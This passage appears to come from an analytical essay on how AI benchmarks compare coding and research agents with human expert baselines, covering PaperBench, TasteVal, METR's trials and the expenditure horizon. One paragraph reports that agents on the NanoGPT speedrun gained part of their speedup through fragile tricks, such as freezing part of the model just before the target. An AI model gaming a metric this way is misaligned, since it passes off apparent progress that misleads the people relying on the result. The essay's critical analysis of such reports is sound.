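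Later papers tend to drop these details. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports 27% for the top agent and 41% for human experts "under comparable conditions". The hardware and instructions were similar, but that sentence leaves out that the human figure is the best of three attempts and covers only three papers.

### Who is ahead, and when

The agent's early lead over people and the people's lead after 24 hours depend on the same choices. Starace and colleagues think that o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and then failed to work out how to improve it, while the people probably spent their first hours digesting the paper. Two other results fit this explanation. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score across all 20 papers only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of the 12 hours allowed,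 so the agents probably left most of the demanding experiments undone.

The exact time of the crossover is less certain. PaperBench graded o1's work only at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours, though this is a small problem because o1's scores were flat. A bigger problem is that the agent's hours and the participants' hours are not equivalent. The agent worked for 36 hours without a break, while a participant could spread 24 hours over two weeks, with evenings to think about what had gone wrong.

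The human curve is also based on the attempts the researchers selected. A typical participant would have overtaken o1 later than the best one did, or perhaps not at all within 48 hours. How much later depends on how much the participants differed.

### How much the best attempt adds

The effect of taking the best of several attempts is easy to calculate if scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let $\mu$ be the average score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

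Take two people. The higher of their scores is the midpoint between them plus half the gap. The gap between two random scores averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the expected best of two is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,\sigma.$$

With three people, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, which averages $3\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the highest score is on average half that distance above the middle:

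$$\mu + \frac{3\sigma}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.85\,\sigma.$$

Suppose that experts average 30 on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10, and an agent scores 37.

| Human mark | Score | Does the agent beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 30 | Yes |
| Best of two | 35.6 | Yes |
| Best of three | 38.5 | No |
| Top tenth of experts | 42.8 | No |
| Best of ten | 45.4 | No |

The experts are the same people in every row. The agent does better than 76% of them, and a report could fairly describe it as either above or below the experts.

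The best-of-three score also depends on which three people take part. The agent would beat all three members of a randomly chosen trio about 44% of the time ($0.758^3$), so whether it "beats the experts" on one paper is close to a coin toss. The best score has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points across trios. Averaging over three papers reduces this to about 4.3 points, which is still large, but Starace and colleagues report the human score as a single number and give error bars only for the models.

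The "expert score" also depends on the budget. Hiring ten experts instead of three raises it from 38.5 to 45.4, even though the experts are no more skilled. TasteVal also uses the best human attempt, so it has the same property. One of OpenAI's newer tests, described in its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, goes further by using the best result anyone has achieved so far, so the mark will rise whenever someone improves on it. Agents in this test try to speed up the training of a small language model, and the report's "current best human solution" cuts the starting time by 72.38%.

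For PaperBench, the missing number is the spread among participants. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average participant would have scored about 33%, still ahead of o1's 26.6%. For the average participant to be no better than o1, the standard deviation would have to be about 17.5 points:

$$\frac{41.4 - 26.6}{0.85} \approx 17.5$$

That would be a large spread, but it is possible for people working part-time on hard problems. The study reports only the best human attempts, so readers can't check the spread. Real scores may not follow a bell curve either. A participant who got stuck on the first day and scored 3% would lower the average a lot without changing the best score.

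### The best attempt or the average one

That participant is a good reason to prefer the best attempt. Someone with the right training can still do badly because of a busy month or an early mistake in setting up the software. The best attempt filters out most of this, so it is closer to what an expert can do and to what many readers mean by "expert". Beating the average participant also doesn't show that AI can do work that the available people can't.

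The rule also suits replication because someone can check the result. A company that badly needed a paper replicated could put three people on it and keep the best attempt, as PaperBench did, but it would have to pay for all three. If each participant worked 12 hours a week, three people for one week and one person for three more would total 72 hours, for a score listed at 48 hours. The company would also need a way to tell which attempt was best. PaperBench had rubrics that each took several weeks to write, and most employers have nothing similar.

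For anybody deciding whether to give a job to an agent or to a new hire, the average score is more relevant than the best of three, because an employer who hires one person can expect an average performer. In the invented example, an agent scoring 37 would do better than about three out of four people the employer might hire, but a best-of-three baseline would still put it behind "the experts".

The average is also the better main figure for judging safety thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement refers to a strong mid-career research engineer, not the best of several, so an agent would probably reach that level before it matched the best of three. However, the average partly depends on how well the researchers recruited and motivated participants, and a few who stop trying can lower it enough to make a mediocre agent look expert.

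A study can score the agent by whichever rule it chooses for the humans. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 cost $400 and grading it cost $66, so three graded runs come to about $1,400 per paper. They already had three runs of every agent on every paper, so they could have reported the best of them alongside the average at no extra cost.

### PaperBench in 2026

The human code score, 72.4%, was the first part of the baseline to be beaten. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that turns a paper into a detailed plan and then writes the code file by file. The system scored 75.9% on the same three papers, and Li, Li and colleagues reported that it surpassed "PhD-level human experts". They used PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant in which the judge only reads the code and no one runs it.

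This claim is stronger than it looks in one respect, because Li and colleagues compare the average of DeepCode's three runs, meant to show its typical performance, with the best human attempts. DeepCode's lead over the average participant would have been larger. But the 3.5-point lead is smaller than the 4.5-point margin of error on DeepCode's score, and the human score has its own, unpublished margin. The participants were also graded on more than code. They spent part of their 48 hours trying to run experiments and match results, and would probably have written more of the code if only code had counted.

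In August 2026, Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published scores for several current models:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |

Qwen's table labels the benchmark "PaperBench", with a note underneath that the scores are for code only. Setting the 93.0 beside the human 41.4 would therefore compare a code score with a full one. The right human figure is 72.4, but even that comparison is loose because the judge was Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini, the models had at most 12 hours, and the human score covers only three papers. The judge doesn't seem to have passed everything, since Qwen's previous model scored below 65. But judges do have trouble with this type of requirement. When Starace and colleagues compared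 o3-mini's verdicts with those of human graders, it did worse on code than on execution or results.

The best current models are therefore very probably better than the 2025 participants at writing the code for a paper. Their performance on the full task is harder to predict. In o1's results, code scores predicted full scores only weakly, with a correlation of 0.48. For a code score of 93%, the line that Starace and colleagues fitted gives a full score of about 47%, slightly above the human score of 41.4%. But o1's code score averaged about 43%, so this is a guess well outside the range of the data. A model that writes much better code may also be much better at running it.

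Familiarity with the papers may also have helped the newer models. The 20 papers date from 2024, and code for almost all of them is online. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were mostly unaffected but warned that later ones might have seen solutions in training. Evidence from social science is mildly reassuring. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, agents could rarely identify a paper from anonymised materials, and did about as well on papers from after their training data ended. But PaperBench gives candidates the whole paper, so they don't need to identify it.

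OpenAI, which built PaperBench, used ten of the benchmark's 20 papers in its December 2025 safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex, with one attempt at each and no web browsing. OpenAI reported a new high among its own models and did not compare the result with human performance. Its March 2026 report on GPT-5.4 Thinking no longer listed PaperBench among the tests of AI self-improvement.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the human figure. The 2025 conference version of Starace and colleagues' paper repeats the finding that models "do not yet outperform the human baseline", which was true of the models they tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's page for the benchmark still carried the finding in its April 2025 wording.

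## Experts who work with AI help

PaperBench's participants could use AI assistants, so their 41.4% is the score of machine-learning PhDs with the tools available by early 2025. That makes it an AI-assisted baseline, meaning a human baseline whose participants could, or had to, use AI tools. Benchmarks differ in how much help they allow:

| Benchmark | AI help for the people | What the agent competes with |
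|---|---|---|
| HCAST | None | A person working without AI |
| RE-Bench | Allowed | A person with the AI tools of 2024 |
| PaperBench | Allowed | A person with the AI tools of early 2025 |
| AppSci-Bench | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running on Opus 4.8 | A person with the same model as the agent |
| TasteVal | An AI system writes and runs all the code, but people may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results | A person's research judgment |

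Barring people from using AI makes sense when their times are used to measure a task's difficulty, as on HCAST. If METR let its baseliners use the newest models, their times would get shorter every year, and a model's time horizon could fall even though the model had not changed.

Employers usually need to compare an agent with people who use AI tools, because their employees already have them. Suppose an analyst scores 60 on a task alone and 75 with an AI assistant, and an agent scores 70. The agent beats the analyst working alone, but a firm whose analysts all have AI assistants would get worse work by switching to it. The firm might still switch if the agent were much cheaper.

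AI-assisted baselines also go out of date faster. A 2026 model that beats RE-Bench's experts has beaten people using 2024 AI tools, and the same people might do much better with current ones.

### Whether AI tools raise a human score

Access to AI may help or hinder experts. Kwa and colleagues warn that RE-Bench's human scores may be biased upwards because participants could use AI, but experienced developers in METR's early 2025 trial were slower with it.

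For that trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on those projects, averaging two hours each. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

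The measure of interest is the percentage change in working time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI barred}} - 1$$

Developers predicted that $S$ would be −24%, and after the study they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted speedups of 39% and 38%.

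The developers could have matched their unaided speed by not using the tools, but they presumably thought the tools were saving them time. Allowing people to use AI can therefore lower a human score when they misjudge how it affects their work.

The result may not carry over to most benchmarks, however. These developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments on artificial programming tasks in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster, and several studies in which less experienced workers gained the most. RE-Bench's tasks are self-contained and new to the people attempting them, so they probably resemble those experiments more than the METR trial. My best reading of the evidence would be

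 that AI help raised RE-Bench's human scores somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. RE-Bench, PaperBench and AppSci-Bench each gave all their participants the same permission, so their data can't show its effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI allowed (the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants chose not to submit some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged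 more people from taking part.

Benchmarks that bar human experts from using AI will face the same problem. The engineers who still accept work without AI may not be typical of good engineers, and they may be out of practice at it. For its own trial, METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay, among other remedies, which would make human baselines even more expensive.

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but dividing an AI-assisted score by a self-reported speedup would be a poor way to recover the unaided score. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more value they produced, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra jobs that matter less. They also put their gain in value in March 2025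 at 1.3 times, although the first trial found that AI slowed its developers down at about that time. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### The same model with and without a person

In *AppSci-Bench*, people and the agent under test had the same model. Each of the seven tasks is to build a working AI agent for a business. A simulated business user gives a vague brief and reveals the details only when asked, and the benchmark then tests the finished product on new data.

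The two people who attempted each task and the agent scored as follows:

| Product to build | Two human attempts | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Turns customer calls into records | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finds policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Makes slide decks | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Serves airline customers | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answers questions about customer data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
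| Serves bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agent trails the stronger person on six of the seven tasks, but it beats the average of the two people on three tasks and nearly matches it on a fourth. Across all seven, the stronger attempts average 0.66, the weaker ones 0.49 and the agent 0.54.

With so few attempts, a single task can decide the comparison. The two people average 0.58 and the agent averages 0.54, but without the invoice task both averages are 0.51. The agent's results on invoices varied a lot between builds, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

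The agent's figures average three *successful* builds, although the benchmark's main measure gives a zero to any build that doesn't produce a usable product. If, say, one build in five failed, counting the failures would lower the agent's average from 0.54 to 0.43, below the weaker human attempts. METR does the opposite with HCAST, dropping people's failed attempts and counting those of models.

Another choice may have slightly lowered the agent's score. The comparison uses builds in which the agent was told to write its own tests and use them to improve its product. Opus 4.8 scored a little higher overall without those instructions, though the difference was within the noise.

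The people's main advantage may have been in asking questions. They got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated user, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Opus 5. But the comparison doesn't isolate what a person adds to the model, because the people worked in Claude Code while the agent ran in the benchmark's own software. *AppSci-Bench* found that the choice between the two can change a model's score substantially.

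### TasteVal: judgment without the coding

TasteVal (October 2026) controls the AI help much more tightly. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code. They call this skill experimental research taste.

In every run, a "Researcher", who is either a person or the model under test, describes an experiment in words. A "Coder", always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. One AI monitor rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports that contain research advice.

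The eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret but published another they didn't use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on that selection predicts new text in each language.

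The 24 experts each wrote a short literature review during their paid reading time. They then had the same GPU budget as the models and worked for a median of 67 hours. Each task had three attempts on average, and the best one became the reference.

#### The compute multiplier

The multiplier of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is a ratio of GPU times at equal scores:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's GPU hours}}{\text{model's GPU hours}}$$

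If the expert reaches a score after 40 GPU hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Experiments run one at a time, so the model needs half the time on the same hardware, but it couldn't necessarily match the expert's time with half the hardware.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the stronger run's hours until it first reached that score, and the weaker run's full budget of 40 hours.

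Under this rule, a tiny difference in final scores can change the multiplier by a factor of at least four. Suppose a person and a model both make their last improvement at hour 20. If the model ends slightly ahead, it reached the person's final score by hour 20, and the multiplier is at least $40/20 = 2$. If the person ends slightly ahead, the multiplier is at most $20/40 = 0.5$. This is one reason to look at the final scores as well, although averaging over many runs and tasks reduces the problem.

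The 2.3 figure is also indirect. A model gets no extra credit for exceeding the best human score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an older one, Opus 5.0. They then convert the result into human units, using models that can be measured against both humans and Opus 5.0.

| System | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
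| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the expert's GPU time, but its final scores were only 14% higher. Both figures can be right, because late improvements usually take far more experiments than early ones. The choice of measure matters for forecasts because the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

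The comparison is demanding in one respect, because it sets a model's typical result over six runs per task against the best human attempt, which is usually well above the average one, as on PaperBench. For the multiplier, the human reference even uses the fewest GPU hours any participant needed to reach each score, so it can combine one person's fast start with another's strong finish.

#### What the people did differently

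People proposed an average of about 49 experiments per run, twice as many as Opus 5.5. They usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. The strongest people began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

The set-up may have suited the models better. The monitor rejected 5.6 human proposals per run, compared with 0.5 from Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the rejected human proposals were described too vaguely. Their rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten, which suggests that people were still learning how to work this way. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't treat them as clear evidence that the baseline was too low.

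They checked whether the split between Researcher and Coder held models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the split and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the noise. They didn't run the same check on people, who would normally read the code and so may have been held back more by the split.

Jaffe and Sherburn also list reasons why the result may overstate what AI can do in real research. Their tasks have clear scores that usually take less than ten minutes to compute, they need only one GPU, and someone else has already chosen the problem. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human submissions did either. About 72% of the human submissions combined known methods and 20% used a standard recipe.

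TasteVal shows that a leading model can match or beat strong researchers' judgment on well-defined problems when both have the same AI coder. It doesn't show how the model compares with researchers who use AI however they like. A researcher who could ask Opus 5.5 for ideas and choose among them might do better than either would alone.

### Comparing by cost

A human run on TasteVal cost $9,123. About $8,000 of that was salary, for 67 hours at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. An Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human run.

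The gap is even larger for the reference, which is the best human attempt at each task. Finding it took an average of three runs per task and cost about $27,000, nearly 100 times as much as one Opus 5.5 run. But neither figure includes the roughly 30 hours spent designing and building each task. A company with a messier problem would have to do similar work before giving the problem to an agent.

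Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents might do much better if they could spend as much as the people did. In a note from July 24, 2026, METR (2026) argues that the raw score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that a comparison has to account for spending if the returns are high. On PaperBench, tripling o1's time hardly raised its score. On TasteVal, Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest, so the budget clearly matters there.

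#### The expenditure horizon

Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues propose a way to count spending in a METR note published three days earlier. TasteVal cites the note as evidence that agents "approach the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers" on certain optimisation problems, but the note's conclusions are more modest.

METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. If people need $c$ dollars for each 1% improvement, and the agent achieves an improvement of $g(x)$ percent with $x$ dollars, the horizon is the value of $x$ at which

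$$g(x) = \frac{x}{c}.$$

The definition assumes that agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but a second agent of the same kind finds few left. So an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget might not beat one on a $100,000 budget.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which took them roughly 140 hours and sped up training by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. After combining this with an AI model's estimates for the other improvements, METR estimated about 16 hours for each 1%, or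 $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. A person with $10,000 would be expected to get about 4%, at $2,500 for each 1%. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest, so it judges that agents working alone had so far made little difference to the contest.

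The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest came largely from fragile tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

The human cost is the weakest part of the calculation. It relies on contributors' memories, and leaves out much of the time they spent thinking and discussing ideas. METR tried other values:

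| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The agent's curve flattens quickly, so a small change in the slope of the human line moves the crossing point a long way. The speedup at the crossing point changes much less, so METR trusts it more than the dollar figure.

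In the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost throughout, so the curves never cross and there is no horizon within the budgets they tested. This differs from the speedrun partly because Opus 5.5 is a newer model. People had also spent two years improving the speedrun before the agents began, while TasteVal's tasks were new and probably offered more easy improvements.

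Neither study measures what a person and an agent achieve together for a given budget. METR expects the combination to do better than either alone if people use AI efficiently, but notes that its 2025 trial is evidence that they don't always. It says an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organise.

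## What published reports mean by matching experts

Suppose an agent scores as high as the human baseline on some benchmark, and its developer concludes that it matches human experts. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes five premises:

1. The people in the baseline are experts.
2. They performed near their best.
3. The summary rule represents them.
4. The tasks represent their work.
5. The agent worked under comparable conditions.

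Developers and evaluators rarely state these assumptions, and each one fails on at least one well-known test. When one fails, the results usually still support a claim about a narrower group of people or a narrower kind of work.

### The five premises

People can be experts in a field without being experts in the tasks they are tested on. In one medical study, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80–85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026), a review of such comparisons, notes that the physicians were generalists and the cases were extreme. Patients like these would normally see a specialist, so the study doesn't show that the system matches the doctors who would treat them.

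Recruiting from the right field doesn't settle the matter either. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and "Diamond" is a selection from it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human scores from many benchmarks, lists two for Diamond. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's subject scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A model at 75% beats one group of experts and loses to the other. (GPQA's creators chose the Diamond questions partly because their own experts had answered them correctly, which probably raised the first figure.)

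Researchers can avoid arguments about degrees by choosing experts by their performance. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It ranked 48 people by how much each had understood per unit of time and took the top ten as its experts. This method works well if the pool includes strong people, since the top ten of a weak pool may not be experts.

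Real experts may perform below their best. METR's contractors could often earn more by giving up on a hard task than by continuing. On the full GPQA set, experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified themselves. The physicians in the medical study couldn't use a search engine or consult a colleague.

When a study resembles a normal working day, the 65% is a fairer measure of what an employer gets than the 74%, because people at work make slips too. That argument doesn't apply to the medical study, because doctors do look things up at work. Contests avoid most of the problem, since contestants want to win. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that an AI system called Physics Supernova scored 23.5 out of 30 at the 2025 International Physics Olympiad and ranked 14th out of 406 participants. But the olympiad's contestants are secondary-school students,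 so the rank is little evidence of how the system compares with professional physicists.

The rule for combining people's results can produce a score that doesn't describe any one person. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, online crowd workers averaged 77%, but a human panel scored 98%. The panel got credit for a puzzle if at least two participants solved some part of it. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one published human score is 35%. It counts every problem that at least one team solved when 40 strong undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours.

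Each rule suits some question. For example, a company with 40 mathematicians cares what they can solve between them. The error usually comes when somebody later quotes the combined 35% as what "experts" score.

Automatically scored tasks leave out much of what experts do, above all deciding what is worth doing. On TasteVal, for example, someone else had already chosen the problem. OpenAI's test of speeding up the training of a small language model has a similar limit. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, warns that the test "does not demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

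Taking tasks from real jobs is a partial answer. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 such tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and judged the results without knowing who had produced them. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's on just under half of the tasks. But somebody had still specified each task in advance. Margondai and colleagues add that the popular claim of models doing this work a hundred times faster and more cheaply leaves out the cost of specifying the work, checking it and fitting it into other work.

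Agents and people rarely work under the same conditions, and the difference can reverse the result. With a two-hour budget, the best agents on RE-Bench scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Some systems also receive outside help. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but experts had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems then computed for days. In 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think earned a certified gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 while working, like the contestants, from the ordinary wording and within the time limit.

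However, testing agents and humans under identical conditions may be the wrong goal. An agent can work all night or make 16 attempts at once, and an employer would want to use those advantages. It then makes more sense to compare the two by cost or by deadline than to give both the same hours. METR's expenditure horizon is an attempt at such a comparison.

### Eight published statements

The table below applies the five-part form to eight statements from 2025 and 2026. Four come from AI developers, two from evaluators and two from Stanford's survey. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment of its November model. A dash means the passage making the claim omits that part.

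| Statement | S, system | T, summary | P, people | C, conditions | D, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 78.05% on bugs that took "experienced OpenAI researchers" hours to days | GPT-6 Astra | One known solution per bug | OpenAI researchers, number not given | People: their normal work. Agent: — | 41 bugs from OpenAI's own experiments |
| OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz: "meets the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement" | GPT-6.2 Astra | — | OpenAI's researchers as of 2024, each with an imagined engineer to help | — | — |
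| Anthropic: "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" | Claude Mythos 5.1 | — | Anthropic's research staff | — | — |
| Google DeepMind: 1.04 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the human reference | Gemini 3 Pro | One human-written solution per task | Whoever wrote the solutions | Agent: on most tasks, the best of 16 two-hour runs | Five machine-learning problems |
| METR: tasks that take a person about a work week | GPT-6 Astra | Time to finish, mostly estimated | Someone like a new hire or freelancer | Agent: no matching time limit | Tasks with checkable answers |
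| AI Security Institute: competitive with or better than "human experts" | AI systems in general | — | "Human experts" | — | A growing number of fields |
| Stanford HAI: "roughly half of what PhD experts achieve" | Several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro | — | "PhD experts" | — | Questions about scientific papers |
| Stanford HAI: "outperform the best human chemists" | The best frontier models | The best chemist here, the average elsewhere | "Human chemists" | — | Over 2,700 chemistry questions |

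Five of the eight statements include no information about conditions. Most describe the people, but usually only by job title or degree.

OpenAI's debugging test comes closest to experts' real work. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, which OpenAI places below the level that would indicate "High" capability. The human score is 100% because OpenAI chose bugs that its researchers had already solved. Nobody knows how many another OpenAI researcher, new to the experiment, would solve. The people who fixed the bugs had probably worked on those experiments, so they had the kind of context that made METR's maintainers much faster than its contractors. The 22-point gap therefore probably exaggerates how far the model is behind a typical researcher new to the code.

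EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI decided GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, had not. That level compares a model with an imagined extra engineer for every OpenAI researcher. OpenAI can't measure an imagined engineer's score, so it has to judge from tests and experience. Its judgment is still more credible than most claims to match experts, because reaching the level commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards and so gives it little reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, praises it for "admitting this rather than dodging".

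Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "well below" its own staff. The staff are a clearly defined group, but "well below" has no scale. It could describe a model that does every task badly or one that does half the tasks perfectly and can't start the rest.

Anthropic's biology reviewers mostly agreed that the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's safety report. These reviewers did have a scale, on which some rated the model a "knowledgeable specialist" and none rated it a "world-leading expert". These labels are more informative, although they depend on each reviewer's idea of what a specialist can do.

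Stanford HAI's "roughly half" comes from *PaperArena* (2025), a benchmark of research questions that an agent can answer only by using software tools and combining evidence from scientific papers. The best system got 38.78% right overall and 18.47% on the hard questions, while the PhD experts got 83.5%. The gap looks larger in error rates, because the system was wrong nearly four times as often as the experts (61.2% versus 16.5%).

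Stanford HAI doesn't give the number of experts, their fields or the time they had. It presents the result as evidence about "end-to-end scientific research tasks", but answering questions about papers is only part of research. All the models in its comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the 38.8% is a poor guide to what the best agents could do by the end of 2026. The experts' 83.5% is likely to stay useful for longer, though it would be more useful if Stanford HAI described the experts.

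Some benchmarks report percentiles that sound like comparisons with people but are calculated against machine-generated solutions. The original MLE-bench ranked agents against human competitors on Kaggle leaderboards. OpenAI's newer, 72-problem version, MLE-Bench Revised, also reports a percentile, but OpenAI calculates it against solutions it generated with a separate system that uses extra computing power. A 60th-percentile score there therefore doesn't mean that a model beat 60% of any group of people.

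A developer can also describe the same model very differently to different readers. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model handles "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". In the safety report for the same launch, it says research debugging is "not fully solved". Both statements may be true, since "unmatched" could refer to other AI models, but many readers of the launch page will take it as a comparison with human professionals.

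### Different meanings of "matches"

The two descriptions of ChemBench, the set of chemistry questions, come from the same chapter of Stanford HAI's survey. According to the chapter's opening highlights and a later table, the best models surpass the *average* of the human experts. According to the main text in between, they outperform "the best human chemists". The second claim is much stronger, since an agent can beat the average expert and still lose to the best of ten.

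"Parity" is just as vague. OpenAI's launch page includes the assessment that GPT-6 Astra's 96% on ARC-AGI-3 is "effectively reaching human parity". A model that beats the median person on nearly every level does better than typical people but may not match the best.

GDPval's measure can also mislead because it counts ties in the model's favour. Suppose graders compare 100 pairs, prefer the model's work 30 times, prefer the expert's 50 times and rate the other 20 as equal. The model is "as good as or better than" the expert half the time, which may suggest they are evenly matched even though graders preferred the expert's work more often.

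Researchers may also call an agent statistically indistinguishable from experts when a test finds no significant difference. A small or noisy study rarely finds one, so this can be very weak evidence. Suppose ten experts average 6.7 points out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an agent averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2 over five runs. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5} + \frac{0.5^2}{10}} \approx 0.91.$$

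The agent is 2.2 points behind the experts, or about 2.4 standard errors, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level with so few runs. If 20 runs gave the same average and spread, the gap would be about 4.6 standard errors and clearly significant, so the claim that the agent "matches" the experts depends on the small number of runs.

#### Within a margin of the best

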